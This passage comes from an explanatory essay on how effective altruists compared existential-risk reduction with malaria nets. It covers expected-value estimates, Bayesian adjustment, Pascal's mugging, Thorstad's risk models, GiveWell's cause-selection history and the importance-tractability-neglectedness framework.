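| Malaria nets | $5,500 |

That month GiveWell and Coefficient Giving (2026), the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, announced $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the nets to prevent about 67,000 deaths, at a cost of roughly $4,100 each. By comparison, Ord estimated the cost of eradicating smallpox at less than $15 for each life saved so far.

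The next donation may do less good per dollar than the Congo grant. Lewars (2026), in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, puts that grant at about 16 times GiveWell's benchmark for cost-effectiveness, while GiveWell's current minimum for funding a programme is about 6 times the benchmark. At that minimum, the benefit that costs $4,100 in the Congo would cost about $11,000.

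## Expected-value estimates for reducing extinction risk, and the dispute over them

To compare work on extinction risk with malaria nets, a donor needs to know what the work costs, how far it lowers the probability of extinction, and how much would be lost if humanity died out. Multiplying the last two gives the expected benefit, and dividing the cost by that benefit gives a cost per life or per year of life. GiveWell has death rates and trial results for malaria nets, but people who made this calculation for extinction risk had to guess at least one of the inputs, and usually two.

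### Asteroid defence

Astronomers know how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, used them as his example. He imagined a system that would detect dangerous asteroids over the next century and deflect them if necessary. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The system costs $20 billion.
2. The chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity this century is about one in a million. The system halves it, which is a cut of 0.5 in a million.
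3. Without such an impact, ten billion people would live on Earth at any time for another 1.6 million years, roughly as long as *Homo erectus* lasted. That makes 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life.
4. The expected gain is 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 1.6 × 10¹⁶, or 8 billion years of life, at $2.50 each.

This is cheaper than almost every health programme in the 2006 disease-control data, and cheaper even than the mistaken figure of $3.41 for deworming.

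Nearly all of the gain goes to people who have not been born. If only ten billion living people count, and each would lose 40 years, the same system saves 200,000 years of life at $100,000 for each year saved. Excluding future people therefore raises the estimated cost per year of life 40,000-fold, a far larger change than any likely error in the asteroid data would cause.

Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, repeated the exercise for the searches astronomers had carried out, which had cost about $600 million. He assumed that early warning would give people a 1 in 20 chance of averting the damage, a figure he called a placeholder. For extinction, he used a 1 in 1.5 million chance per century of an impact by an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across, and a 1% chance that such an impact would kill everyone.

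| What an impact would destroy | Result |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the world's people, with no risk of extinction | $31,600 per life saved |
| A future of 10¹⁴ lives on Earth | $18,000 per life saved |
| A future of 10²⁷ lives across the Solar System | About 500 million lives saved per dollar |

At the time, the best ordinary charities could save a life for about $3,500. Asteroid detection was five to nine times less cost-effective on the first two assumptions and more than a trillion times more cost-effective on the third.

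Astronomers have now found nearly all the large asteroids, so further searches will do less good. Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid Detection* cites a 2010 estimate that the remaining danger amounts to 91 expected deaths a year. One non-profit priced a satellite at $450 million. If the satellite removed that danger completely for a century, each life saved would cost about $49,000. Newberry estimated that finding the remaining asteroids would cost under $1,800 per life saved, counting future generations, but he assumed that finding an asteroid removes the danger. With the 1 in 20 chance of success he used earlier, the cost would be under $36,000.

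### Salamon's estimate for AI

Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute gave a similar estimate for artificial intelligence at the institute's 2009 Singularity Summit. A mocking report in The New Atlantis (2009) gives two of her inputs, a 7% risk from AI and about 7 billion lives affected, which together imply 490 million expected deaths. Salamon concluded that research on the risk would save about eight lives per dollar.

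For that to be true, each dollar must lower the probability of extinction by slightly more than one in a billion. If every dollar did as much, $61 million would eliminate the 7% risk. Later dollars would presumably achieve less than the first ones, but even the first dollars' effect was a guess, because nobody had measured how research on AI risk changes the probability of a disaster.

Salamon warned her audience not to trust the calculation too much, but said the bargain seemed robust. She later withdrew the claim of robustness and said her estimate of what a donation achieves had fallen but was still high.

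Salamon's estimate did not depend on future generations, so someone who gives no weight to possible people could reject Matheny's $2.50 figure but would still have to answer hers. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* makes a more cautious calculation of the same type, counting only the 7.6 billion people alive when it was written. They had an average of 32.5 years left, so they would lose 247 billion years of life if extinction were immediate. The essay assumes a 1% risk of extinction this century. Eliminating that risk would save at most about 2.5 billion expected years of life, and would have to cost less than $250 billion to match a charity that saves a year of life for $100. Whether it would cost more or less than that is again unknown.

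### Bostrom's tiny reductions

Bostrom's estimates of the value of reducing existential risk were so large that the cost of doing so hardly seemed to matter. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012), published in a journal the following year, began with a deliberately modest future in which a billion people live on Earth for a billion years, which gives 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10⁸ lives, a hundred times as much as saving a million people.

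He estimated that the future could contain at least 10⁵² lives if it included space settlement and simulated minds. He wrote that even if this estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point (10⁻²⁰) would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His inputs actually give 10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives, which is 10²¹ times a billion, not 10¹¹. The published figure is too low by a factor of ten billion, but correcting it doesn't change the conclusion, which shows that the calculation is hardly constrained by evidence.

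Bostrom also suggested that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for its effect on existential risk, good or bad, than for the lives themselves. If so, someone who donates to malaria nets also affects existential risk, but doesn't know whether the donation raises or lowers it. The same difficulty applies to his own example of lowering the risk by 10⁻²⁰. He named no project that would do this, and nobody could tell such a project from one that raised the risk by the same amount. He concedes in a footnote that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for this kind of reasoning.

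### Why Karnofsky would not take the estimates literally

Holden Karnofsky had already published a general objection in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He had met many people who thought that charities working on extinction must be the best to support, because saving humanity is so valuable that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. He objected that they ranked options by estimated value and ignored how reliable each estimate was. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses wildly that the same $1,000 would save two lives through medical research. If they took that guess literally, they would let the child drown and put the money into research.

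His other example was a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. A beer-rating site he cited adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer at the site's average of 3.66. Under the same rule, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

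For charities, Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, to work out the equivalent formula. Let x be the true value of an option, measured from the average option. Before seeing any estimate, the donor believes that x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s₀². This starting belief is called the prior. The donor then gets an estimate e, which equals x plus a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance sₑ². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of x, given e, is proportional to

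exp(−x² / 2s₀²) × exp(−(e − x)² / 2sₑ²)

The result is another normal distribution, so its average is also its peak, the point where x²/s₀² + (e − x)²/sₑ² is smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives x/s₀² = (e − x)/sₑ², and therefore

best guess = e × s₀² / (s₀² + sₑ²)

If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 0.5 falls to 2 × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 1.6. An estimate of 10 with a standard error of 10 falls to 10 × 1 / (1 + 100), or about 0.1. The second estimate is five times the first before the adjustment and about one-sixteenth of it afterwards.

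The estimates in this model are as likely to be too low as too high, so the adjustment is needed even when nobody is exaggerating. Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that unbiased errors are also enough to cause the problem at the top of the health rankings. If three options are all worth nothing and their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 0.85.

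### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky invented Pascal's mugging to illustrate reasoning he considered fallacious. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if you refuse. You think he is almost certainly lying. But however small a probability you give his story, he can name a number of victims so large that paying him has the higher expected value.

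People sometimes try to be cautious by assuming that an extravagant estimate has a 99.99% chance of being worthless. An action with a claimed value of X is still worth 0.0001 × X, which grows with X. Karnofsky argued that this discount is far too small. If the estimate is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X, its error has a standard deviation of about X. With a prior whose standard deviation is 1, the formula gives X / (X² + 1), or slightly less than 1/X. A claimed value of a million is therefore adjusted to about a millionth, compared with 100 under the 99.99% rule. Threatening more people thus makes the mugger less persuasive.

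Whether extinction research is like Pascal's mugging depends on the probabilities involved. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews objected that nobody understands AI risk well enough to distinguish a charity that lowers the danger by 10⁻¹⁷ from one that lowers it by far less. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) accepted that arguments from such tiny probabilities are shaky, but denied that people worried about AI depend on them or use them often. Yudkowsky had taken the same position in 2013. He thought some projects had at least a medium chance of reducing existential risk, and that an argument that works with arbitrarily small probabilities no longer responds to evidence. Matthews's criticism applies to Bostrom's 10⁻²⁰, but not to Salamon's estimate, which starts from a 7% risk.

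### The shape of the prior

The mugging result depends on the normal distribution, which gives almost no probability to extreme values. Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity*, pointed out that a value ten standard deviations from the average is about 10²² times less likely than the average itself. Someone with that prior has ruled out extraordinary charities before looking at any. MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, paid for Kaas's essay and stood to gain from its conclusion, but readers can check the mathematics.

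Toby Ord had raised the same issue in the comments on the 2011 post. He agreed that people should adjust estimates towards the average, just as they would expect someone who scored 150 on one IQ test to score lower on the next. But he thought neither a normal nor a log-normal prior was right for the mugging.

A log-normal prior is a natural choice for charities, whose results often differ by factors of ten or a hundred. The same formula then applies to the logarithm of the value. If one standard deviation is a factor of 10 in the prior and a factor of 1,000 in the error, the formula divides the logarithm by 10. A charity that claims to be 10¹⁰ times as good as a typical one is then estimated to be 10 times as good, and one that claims 10²⁰ is estimated to be 100 times as good. The adjustment is drastic, but bigger claims now count for more unless their errors grow fast enough to cancel this.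 Kaas added that the mean of a log-normal distribution is above its median, so the expected value is higher than these figures.

He also tried a power law, in which the chance that a million dollars can save at least X lives falls in proportion to 1/X^1.5, starting from a minimum of 10 lives. One charity in 1,000 would save 1,000 lives or more, and one in a million would save 100,000 or more. Multiplying each threshold by its probability gives 1 for the first group and 0.1 for the second. The two products would be equal if the evidence that a charity belonged to the second group were ten times as strong as the evidence that it belonged to the first. Kaas compared this to meeting a friend in a foreign country. The odds against it may have been billions to one, but a good look at their face is enough to overcome them.

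In 2013 Kaas took $1,000 as the cost of saving a life through international aid and 10 cents as Salamon's figure for saving one through research on AI risk. For aid to be the better choice, the chance that Salamon was right had to be below 1 in 10,000. That is a fair challenge to anyone who dismisses her estimate on general grounds, but it assumes that the estimate is either right or worthless. It also leaves out the possibility that the research makes matters worse, which Kaas acknowledged donors would have to check for.

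### Which prior to use

Even if everyone agreed on the shape of the prior, they would still have to choose its average and spread. Karnofsky asked whether an estimate for a deworming charity should start from the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average of all charity, and noted that nobody had any of these figures. When the beer site weakened its prior, obscure beers ranked above the famous ones.

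David Barry, a reader of the post, showed how much the spread matters. He took $100 as the published cost of saving a life by treating schistosomiasis and assumed that 95% of such charities did worse. The typical charity then saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differ by a factor of 10,000, and for $260 if they differ by a factor of 10. Barry thought GiveWell believed in something like the larger spread and Giving What We Can in something like the smaller, which would explain why they disagreed about the same charities.

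Karnofsky declined to give a number for his own prior. He thought his intuition drew on more information than he could write down, and that a rough formula that omitted most of it would do worse. He admitted that trusting intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants. He had more confidence in his intuitions than in the formula, and would probably have kept his view even if someone had refuted the mathematics. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) criticises this kind of Bayesian adjustment as a solution, because it replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that requires inputs nobody has.

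An adjustment can also count the same doubts twice. If Salamon had already lowered her figure because it seemed too good to be true, a donor who lowers it again for the same reason will end up with an estimate that is too low.

When Kaas's essay appeared, Karnofsky replied that he agreed with its title. In his view, Bayesian adjustment defeats the case for an existential-risk charity only if the charity relies on the size of the stakes and has no strong argument that it can make a difference. This claim was narrower than the one many readers had taken from the 2011 post. The formula explains why a rough estimate deserves less weight than a solid one, but it can't be used to determine how rough the estimates for AI or asteroids are.

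### One long argument or many weak ones

In 2014 Karnofsky restated his objection as a contrast between "sequence thinking" and "cluster thinking". A sequence thinker builds one chain of reasoning, gives each step a probability, and acts on the resulting expected value. A cluster thinker considers what several separate arguments recommend and limits the influence of each according to how reliable it is.

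Suppose someone speculatively calculates that project A is a million times better than project B, while past experience, expert opinion and the records of the two organisations all mildly favour B. In a single expected-value calculation, the factor of a million outweighs the other evidence, so A comes out ahead. A cluster thinker gives the speculative calculation no more weight than each of the other three considerations, and so chooses B.

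GiveWell's companion piece, *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, compares two cases that are both given a 50% probability, the second on the basis of much weaker reasoning. A standard calculation treats them alike, but a cluster thinker is more hesitant about the second.

The shrinkage formula gives some support to using many arguments. One estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks to 0.1. A hundred independent estimates that average 10 have a combined error of only 1, and shrink to 5. But if all hundred rely on the same guess, they are worth no more than one. Kaas observed that one strong piece of evidence can do as much as several weak ones, so the total strength of the evidence is what counts.

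Cluster thinking protects a donor against a single mistake in a long calculation. But it would also lead the donor to reject a correct argument that was still new and little supported, as the case for worrying about AI was in 2009. Someone must also decide how far to limit each argument, which is as much a matter of judgement as choosing a prior. Karnofsky thought sequence thinking was better for generating and discussing ideas, but preferred cluster thinking for final decisions.

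### If every century is dangerous

David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford, attacked the calculations in another way. He accepted expected value and the importance of future people, and asked how long humanity would last after surviving this century. His *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model by Ord. Every century carries the same risk of extinction r, and every century that humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is

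v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, close to the 19% from FHI's 2008 survey, the expected value of the whole future is only that of four centuries like this one, compared with 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose a project reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Survival brings this century's value v plus the expected value of everything afterwards, v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

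f × r × v/r = f × v

The level of risk, r, cancels out because a higher r means that there is more danger to remove but also that humanity will probably die out soon afterwards anyway. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Reducing it by a trillionth of its level is worth a trillionth of a century, which may be worth less than lifting a few people out of poverty.

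With a constant risk of 20% per century, preventing an asteroid from causing extinction saves an expected five centuries instead of the 1.6 million years in Matheny's estimate. The same $20 billion then buys 2.5 million years of life at $8,000 each.

*Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2024) makes a related criticism of people who treat risk over the whole future as if it were risk in one century. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives require humanity to last for a billion years, or ten million centuries. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity must keep the average risk below about two in a million per century. A cut of "one millionth of one percentage point" in the risk over that whole period would therefore require an extraordinarily safe world, even though the cut sounds tiny.

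Thorstad also relaxed the simple model. If each century's value grows in proportion to its number, counting the present century as the first, a 10% cut in this century's 20% risk is worth half of the present century's value. If value grows with the square of the number, the same cut is worth 4.5 times the present century's value. If value does not grow, reducing the risk by 10% in every future century is worth only five-ninths of the present century's value.

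None of these results is astronomical, but they may still be large compared with the benefits of malaria nets. If v stands for ten billion lives, reducing this century's risk by 1% of its level is worth 100 million lives. At $5,500 per life, GiveWell's average for nets, a donor could spend up to $550 billion on that reduction and do at least as much good per dollar as by buying nets. Under Thorstad's model, it no longer follows that any reduction, however small, must be worth the money, but the work could still be a good use of money, depending on its cost.

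### A dangerous period that ends

The main reply is that the risk will not stay constant. Carl Sagan suggested that technological civilisations go through a "time of perils" when they first become able to destroy themselves, and that those which survive learn to control their powers. If the risk is r for N centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level q, a cut of f in this century's risk is worth

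f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − q)/q

The first part covers the dangerous period and is always less than v. The second part is the chance that the cut carries humanity into the safe period, multiplied by the value of that period. These are Thorstad's results for a 10% cut when the risk in the dangerous period is 20% per century:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
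|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compared two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do almost anything to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

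Thorstad found the evidence for a short dangerous period weak. People who think the present risk is high usually blame new technology, and later technology will be even more powerful. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, more patient and more united. Thorstad answered that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would make their governments' reason to prevent extinction at most twenty times stronger. The risk has to fall by much more than a factor of twenty.

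Leopold Aschenbrenner argued on economic grounds that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. In his model, this spending eventually drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad considered this one of the best arguments, but objected that it makes consumption the source of danger, when most people in this debate worry about technology. It also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer others to pay. Safety technology can also be dangerous, because a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it.

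For lack of space, Thorstad left out the argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single authority able to control every other risk. For people whose main concern is AI, this may be the most important route to safety, so his case against them is incomplete.

Defenders of longtermism don't have to be sure that the danger will pass. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to a dangerous period of two centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% per century. That possibility alone makes the 10% cut worth 16v. If the chance is 0.1% instead, the possibility adds 0.16v, about as much as the 0.1v that the cut is worth if the danger never ends. The value grows without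 limit as the assumed later risk falls, so a small probability of a very safe future can outweigh everything else in the calculation. A donor then has to decide how far to trust that probability, which is the problem Karnofsky raised in 2011.

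## Comparing causes by systematic investigation

In 2011, the year Karnofsky argued against taking expected-value estimates literally, GiveWell began looking beyond its usual charities. Until then it had looked for charities that had proven programmes and could use almost any amount of money, and few qualified. Its new arm, GiveWell Labs, would consider any opportunity in any field. According to Open Philanthropy's *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, GiveWell planned to spend about 25% of its research time on the project, and donors had promised at least $1 million in advance.

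In *GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky described the plan for staff to collect ideas from foundations, academics and lists such as the Copenhagen Consensus, find people who could turn the best ideas into proposals, and investigate the most promising proposals in depth. GiveWell could spend the $1 million at its own discretion if it raised nothing more. He promised to publish the reasoning behind each choice, but did not promise to review every idea or decide by formula.

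### Choosing causes "from the heart"

In May 2012 GiveWell published the post "Strategic Cause Selection", which Open Philanthropy later republished. At most large foundations, it said, the founder or president seemed to pick broad causes, such as US education or the environment, and the staff then devised a strategy and chose grants. GiveWell thought that the staff's part made sense, but that donors chose causes almost entirely "from the heart", without any systematic review. Its working hypothesis was that the choice of cause explains most of the variation in how much good philanthropists do.

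GiveWell had already looked for evidence in the history of philanthropy. For *Philanthropy's success stories*, a staff member went through a casebook of 100 leading foundation projects since 1900. Of the 14 that seemed most impressive, nine dated from before 1950, although 78 of the 100 came later. One possible reason is that governments have since taken over much of this work. US government spending on health rose from 0.26% of GDP in 1902 to 7.06% in 2009. The successful foundations often seemed to have picked an important, overlooked problem, and few had used especially clever tactics. But the casebook left out failures, so it can't show whether foundations that failed had chosen their problems just as carefully.

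GiveWell then examined what foundations were funding. *What Large-Scale Philanthropy Focuses On Today* (Karnofsky, 2012) reported that 46 of 82 large American foundations had programmes on US schools, while two worked on nuclear proliferation and one on biological threats. In a sample of about $20 billion in grants, catastrophic risks other than climate change received 0.1%, or roughly $20 million.

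GiveWell hired the historian Benjamin Soskis to study past philanthropy. Soskis (2013), in *GiveWell Project Review*, found that the vast majority of histories of modern American philanthropy did not rigorously examine its impact. His first case study, summarised in GiveWell's *The first case study from our history of philanthropy project* (2014), examined a $25 million programme that brought health care to homeless people. Congress adopted the programme in a 1987 law, and people had repeatedly told GiveWell that it was one of philanthropy's clearest successes. Soskis agreed that the foundations deserved substantial credit. He added that advocates for the homeless had been campaigning since the early 1980s, and that the programme was ready as a model when Congress decided to act. A funder who copied the programme without such a campaign might achieve much less.

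### From charities to causes

A week after the post on cause selection, GiveWell named four priorities: global health and nutrition, scientific research, reform of academic incentives, and global catastrophic risks. It chose them partly for what it expected to learn, and wasn't confident that they were the best.

In 2013 GiveWell made the cause its unit of analysis. It had begun by evaluating charities, and GiveWell Labs had switched to individual projects, but staff kept changing their opinion of a project as they learned about the field around it. They had to survey the other funders before they could understand even the basic situation of the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence. GiveWell defined a cause as a set of problems or opportunities for which the people involved are likely to interact and evaluators need overlapping knowledge. Another reason GiveWell gave for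 the change was that nearly every major foundation already organised its giving by cause.

GiveWell's new procedure had two stages. It first carried out "shallow" investigations to find out what each problem was, what anyone could do about it and who else was working on it. These took about 20 hours each, though some took much longer. The most promising causes would then get a deeper investigation of about three months. GiveWell did not plan to examine every cause before recommending some.

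### Asteroids, from question to verdict

One of the first shallow investigations was of asteroid detection. GiveWell chose it because an impact could threaten humanity's survival and because, unlike the risk of nuclear war, scientists can estimate the danger from counts of known objects. Coefficient Giving's *Detection of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2013) gives these answers to the three questions:

- **The problem:** Astronomers had found every near-Earth asteroid at least 10 kilometres across, according to NASA, and 911 of an estimated 981 that were larger than one kilometre. The expected toll from the rest was already under 100 deaths a year.
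- **Possible action:** A donor could help pay for a private satellite or lobby a government to fund one. GiveWell had no estimate of what lobbying would cost.
- **Other funders:** Congress had told NASA to find 90% of asteroids over 140 metres across by 2020. The search received about $20 million a year, and reaching the goal even by 2030 would have taken $50 million. But NASA and Congress were still paying attention to the problem.

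In June 2014, GiveWell's *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* (2014) judged asteroids easier to deal with than most catastrophic risks but also more crowded with funders, and did not include them among its leading candidates. The chance of an impact large enough to possibly cause a global catastrophe is about 1 in 700,000 a year, or 1 in 7,000 a century. But astronomers had tracked 93% of the asteroids that could cause one, and none was on course to hit the Earth in the next few centuries. The untracked 7% leave a risk of about 1 in 100,000 for the century.

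The three higher-priority causes were biosecurity, research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and the risks of artificial intelligence. GiveWell thought each might have a chance of 1% or more of causing extreme harm within 50 to 100 years, but stressed that the figure was very hard to estimate. By these estimates, such harm from each was about a thousand times as likely as an asteroid catastrophe. GiveWell therefore ranked asteroids, whose risk had been measured, below three causes whose risks nobody could measure, based on the kind of rough guess that Karnofsky had warned about in 2011.

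The staff also disagreed with each other. Alexander Berger, who led the investigations, was inclined to defer to the majority of AI researchers, who did not seem worried about powerful autonomous systems. Karnofsky thought the stakes justified working on the problem even if the chance of making a difference was fairly low. In early 2015, after a conference on AI risk and a $10 million commitment from Elon Musk, Open Philanthropy called the cause highly important but was unsure how crowded it now was. It put biosecurity first, and turned from investigating causes to looking for staff to hire and grants to make.

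Researchers from the Oxford groups took part in this work. In 2012 Nick Beckstead and volunteers from Giving What We Can collected information on organisations that dealt with catastrophic risks. He later investigated shelters that might help humanity recover from a disaster, and Open Philanthropy's *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery* (2014) calls his conclusion relatively pessimistic. Carl Shulman suggested in a blog post, *Off cuff thoughts on GiveWell's 2013* (2013), that some ordinary donors might put their money in a fund and wait, because GiveWell Labs could find something better.

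### Who devised the three criteria

GiveWell initially listed four criteria for a good cause. There should be a large gap between the world as it is and as it could be, and markets, voters and local donors should have little ability or reason to close it. Few other strong philanthropists should be involved, and those who are should be getting good results. A week later GiveWell shortened this to "potential impact" and "underinvestment by other philanthropists". By 2013 it was also asking about tractability, and in 2014 it judged catastrophic risks by importance, crowdedness and tractability. "Neglectedness" later replaced "crowdedness", and Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection* still lists the three criteria.

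*A framework for strategically selecting a cause*, by the career charity 80,000 Hours, recommended causes that are important, tractable and uncrowded. The charity said it took these names from GiveWell Labs. It had also studied how Giving What We Can, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Copenhagen Consensus chose priorities, and it thanked Beckstead, Shulman and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI, for comments. An EA Forum entry by Pablo (2022) credits Karnofsky with developing the framework around 2013. That seems fair for the names and for combining the three criteria, but two of the ideas were in print by May 2012, and people moved between the groups so often that nobody can fully separate their contributions.

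The mathematical version came from Oxford. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* says that 80,000 Hours benefited from Cotton-Barratt's work in particular.

### The formula

An intuitive assessment can count the same advantage twice. If a cause has hardly any funding, a small grant will go far, and an assessor might reward it once for being neglected and again for being tractable. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* avoids this by defining the criteria so that they multiply to give the good done by an extra dollar:

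good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The three brackets stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness. Tractability is now defined in terms of a percentage increase in resources, so a cause no longer scores higher on it for being small.

Here is an invented example with two causes:

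| | Cause A | Cause B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years gained by solving the whole problem | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Current spending | $100 million | $1 million |
| Share solved by doubling the spending | 5% | 2% |
| Importance: healthy years per 1% solved | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Tractability: % solved per 1% more resources | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Neglectedness: % more resources per extra dollar | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
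| Product: healthy years per extra dollar | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| Cost of a healthy year | $2,000 | $500 |

Cause B is a tenth as important and less than half as tractable, but a hundred times as neglected, so an extra dollar does four times as much good there. This assumes that every dollar of the doubling is equally useful. If the earliest extra dollars do more good, the estimates for both causes rise by a similar factor and B stays ahead.

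The intermediate units cancel when the three factors are multiplied, so anyone who can estimate the good done per dollar directly doesn't need the factors. They help when nobody has tried the work before, because a researcher may be able to look up the size of a problem and its funding, and then has to guess only the tractability.

80,000 Hours converted the factors into scores, with two points for every tenfold difference, so that people could add scores instead of multiplying factors. B's fourfold lead is only 1.2 points on this scale. 80,000 Hours treats a gap of three points or less as a close call and is reasonably confident only when the gap reaches four points, a hundredfold difference.

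### Problems of unknown difficulty

Tractability is hardest to estimate for research, because nobody knows how much work a solution needs. Cotton-Barratt proposed a model for such problems in 2014. He assumed that each problem has a fixed difficulty, defined as the total spending needed to solve it, and that spending less achieves nothing. When people don't know the difficulty to within a factor of ten, he suggested treating it as log-uniform, so every doubling of spending within the plausible range is equally likely to bring success.

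Let a and b be the ends of the range and p the probability that the difficulty lies between them. The chance of success by the time spending reaches x is

p × ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

The slope of this curve is the chance of success from one more dollar:

p / (x ln(b/a))

Suppose the range runs from $1 million to $1 billion and p is 50%. Each doubling of spending then adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success. A doubling costs $1 million when spending stands at $1 million and $100 million when it stands at $100 million, so each dollar adds a hundredth as much to the chance of success at the higher level.

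These figures are what a funder should expect before any work begins. If people have already spent $100 million without success, they know that the easy solutions have failed. The probability that the answer lies in the rest of the range falls to 25%, but that range is now narrower. Together these changes raise the chance of success per dollar by 50%, but an extra dollar is still 67 times less likely to solve the problem than at $1 million.

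A bad guess about the upper limit, b, matters little. If b is $1 trillion instead of $1 billion, the logarithm doubles and the chance per dollar halves. This thousandfold error changes the answer by only a factor of two, whereas the same error in current spending would change it a thousandfold. Cotton-Barratt concluded that tractability may matter less than the other two factors, provided that a solution is possible and might be fairly easy.

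He listed several exceptions. For a perpetual motion machine, p is close to zero and neglect is no advantage. Sending people to other stars is so hard that present spending is far below the range. A problem may also require people to finish a large routine task before any solution can work, and the first dollars have no chance of completing that task.

Someone will probably solve a solvable problem eventually, so the main benefit of extra money is to bring the date forward. In a companion post, Cotton-Barratt supposed that others spend R dollars a year and that having the solution a year sooner is worth B. An extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R of a year, which is worth B/R if the solution arrives this year. He let spending grow at a steady rate f and made these approximations:

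1. The chance of success each year is about p × f / ln(b/x), where p is now the chance of success before spending reaches b.
2. The value of bringing the date forward shrinks as annual spending grows, and adds up over all years to about B / (R × f).
3. Multiplying the two cancels f and leaves pB / (R ln(b/x)).

For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt assumed annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reached 100 times its level at the time of writing. That gives 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), or about $22 of benefit per dollar. The inputs were rough guesses, and he said a more careful calculation might be justified. He also reported that Max Dalton had applied the methods to research on neglected diseases and estimated that well-chosen projects could beat the best existing health programmes.

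In the final formula, B measures importance, 1/R measures neglectedness, and p/ln(b/x) measures tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three criteria and took the match as some evidence that they are robust. The match is weak evidence, because he already knew the criteria, and because most models in which each extra dollar does less than the last will favour causes with little funding.

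### Past attempts to shape the future

None of these models shows whether people can influence events decades away. In 2013 MIRI asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to look for historical cases (MIRI, *How effectively can we plan for future decades?*, 2013). The initial findings, which have the same title, include the cautionary case of Svante Arrhenius, who predicted global warming but expected it to benefit people. If people had believed him and burned fossil fuels faster, they would probably have done harm, even though his physical forecast was accurate.

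Katja Grace, who later led the surveys of AI researchers, studied two cases in depth for MIRI. One was Leó Szilárd, the physicist whom people cite as having foreseen nuclear weapons and acted in time to reduce the danger. MIRI's *New report* (2015) confirms the foresight. He correctly predicted that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any before it. His influence is less clear:

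- In 1934 he secretly patented the chain reaction. He may have wanted to hide it or to alert the military, but the patent did neither.
- He persuaded other physicists to withhold many sensitive results. This largely ended when Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to suppress a paper, and its publication led several powers to start weapons programmes.
- His efforts probably slowed the German project on average, but that project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.
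- In 1939 he and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt, who set up a committee. It does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

Szilárd's example is therefore much better evidence that someone can foresee a dangerous technology than that one person can control it. Joliot-Curie's refusal is also a clear case of the unilateralist's curse.

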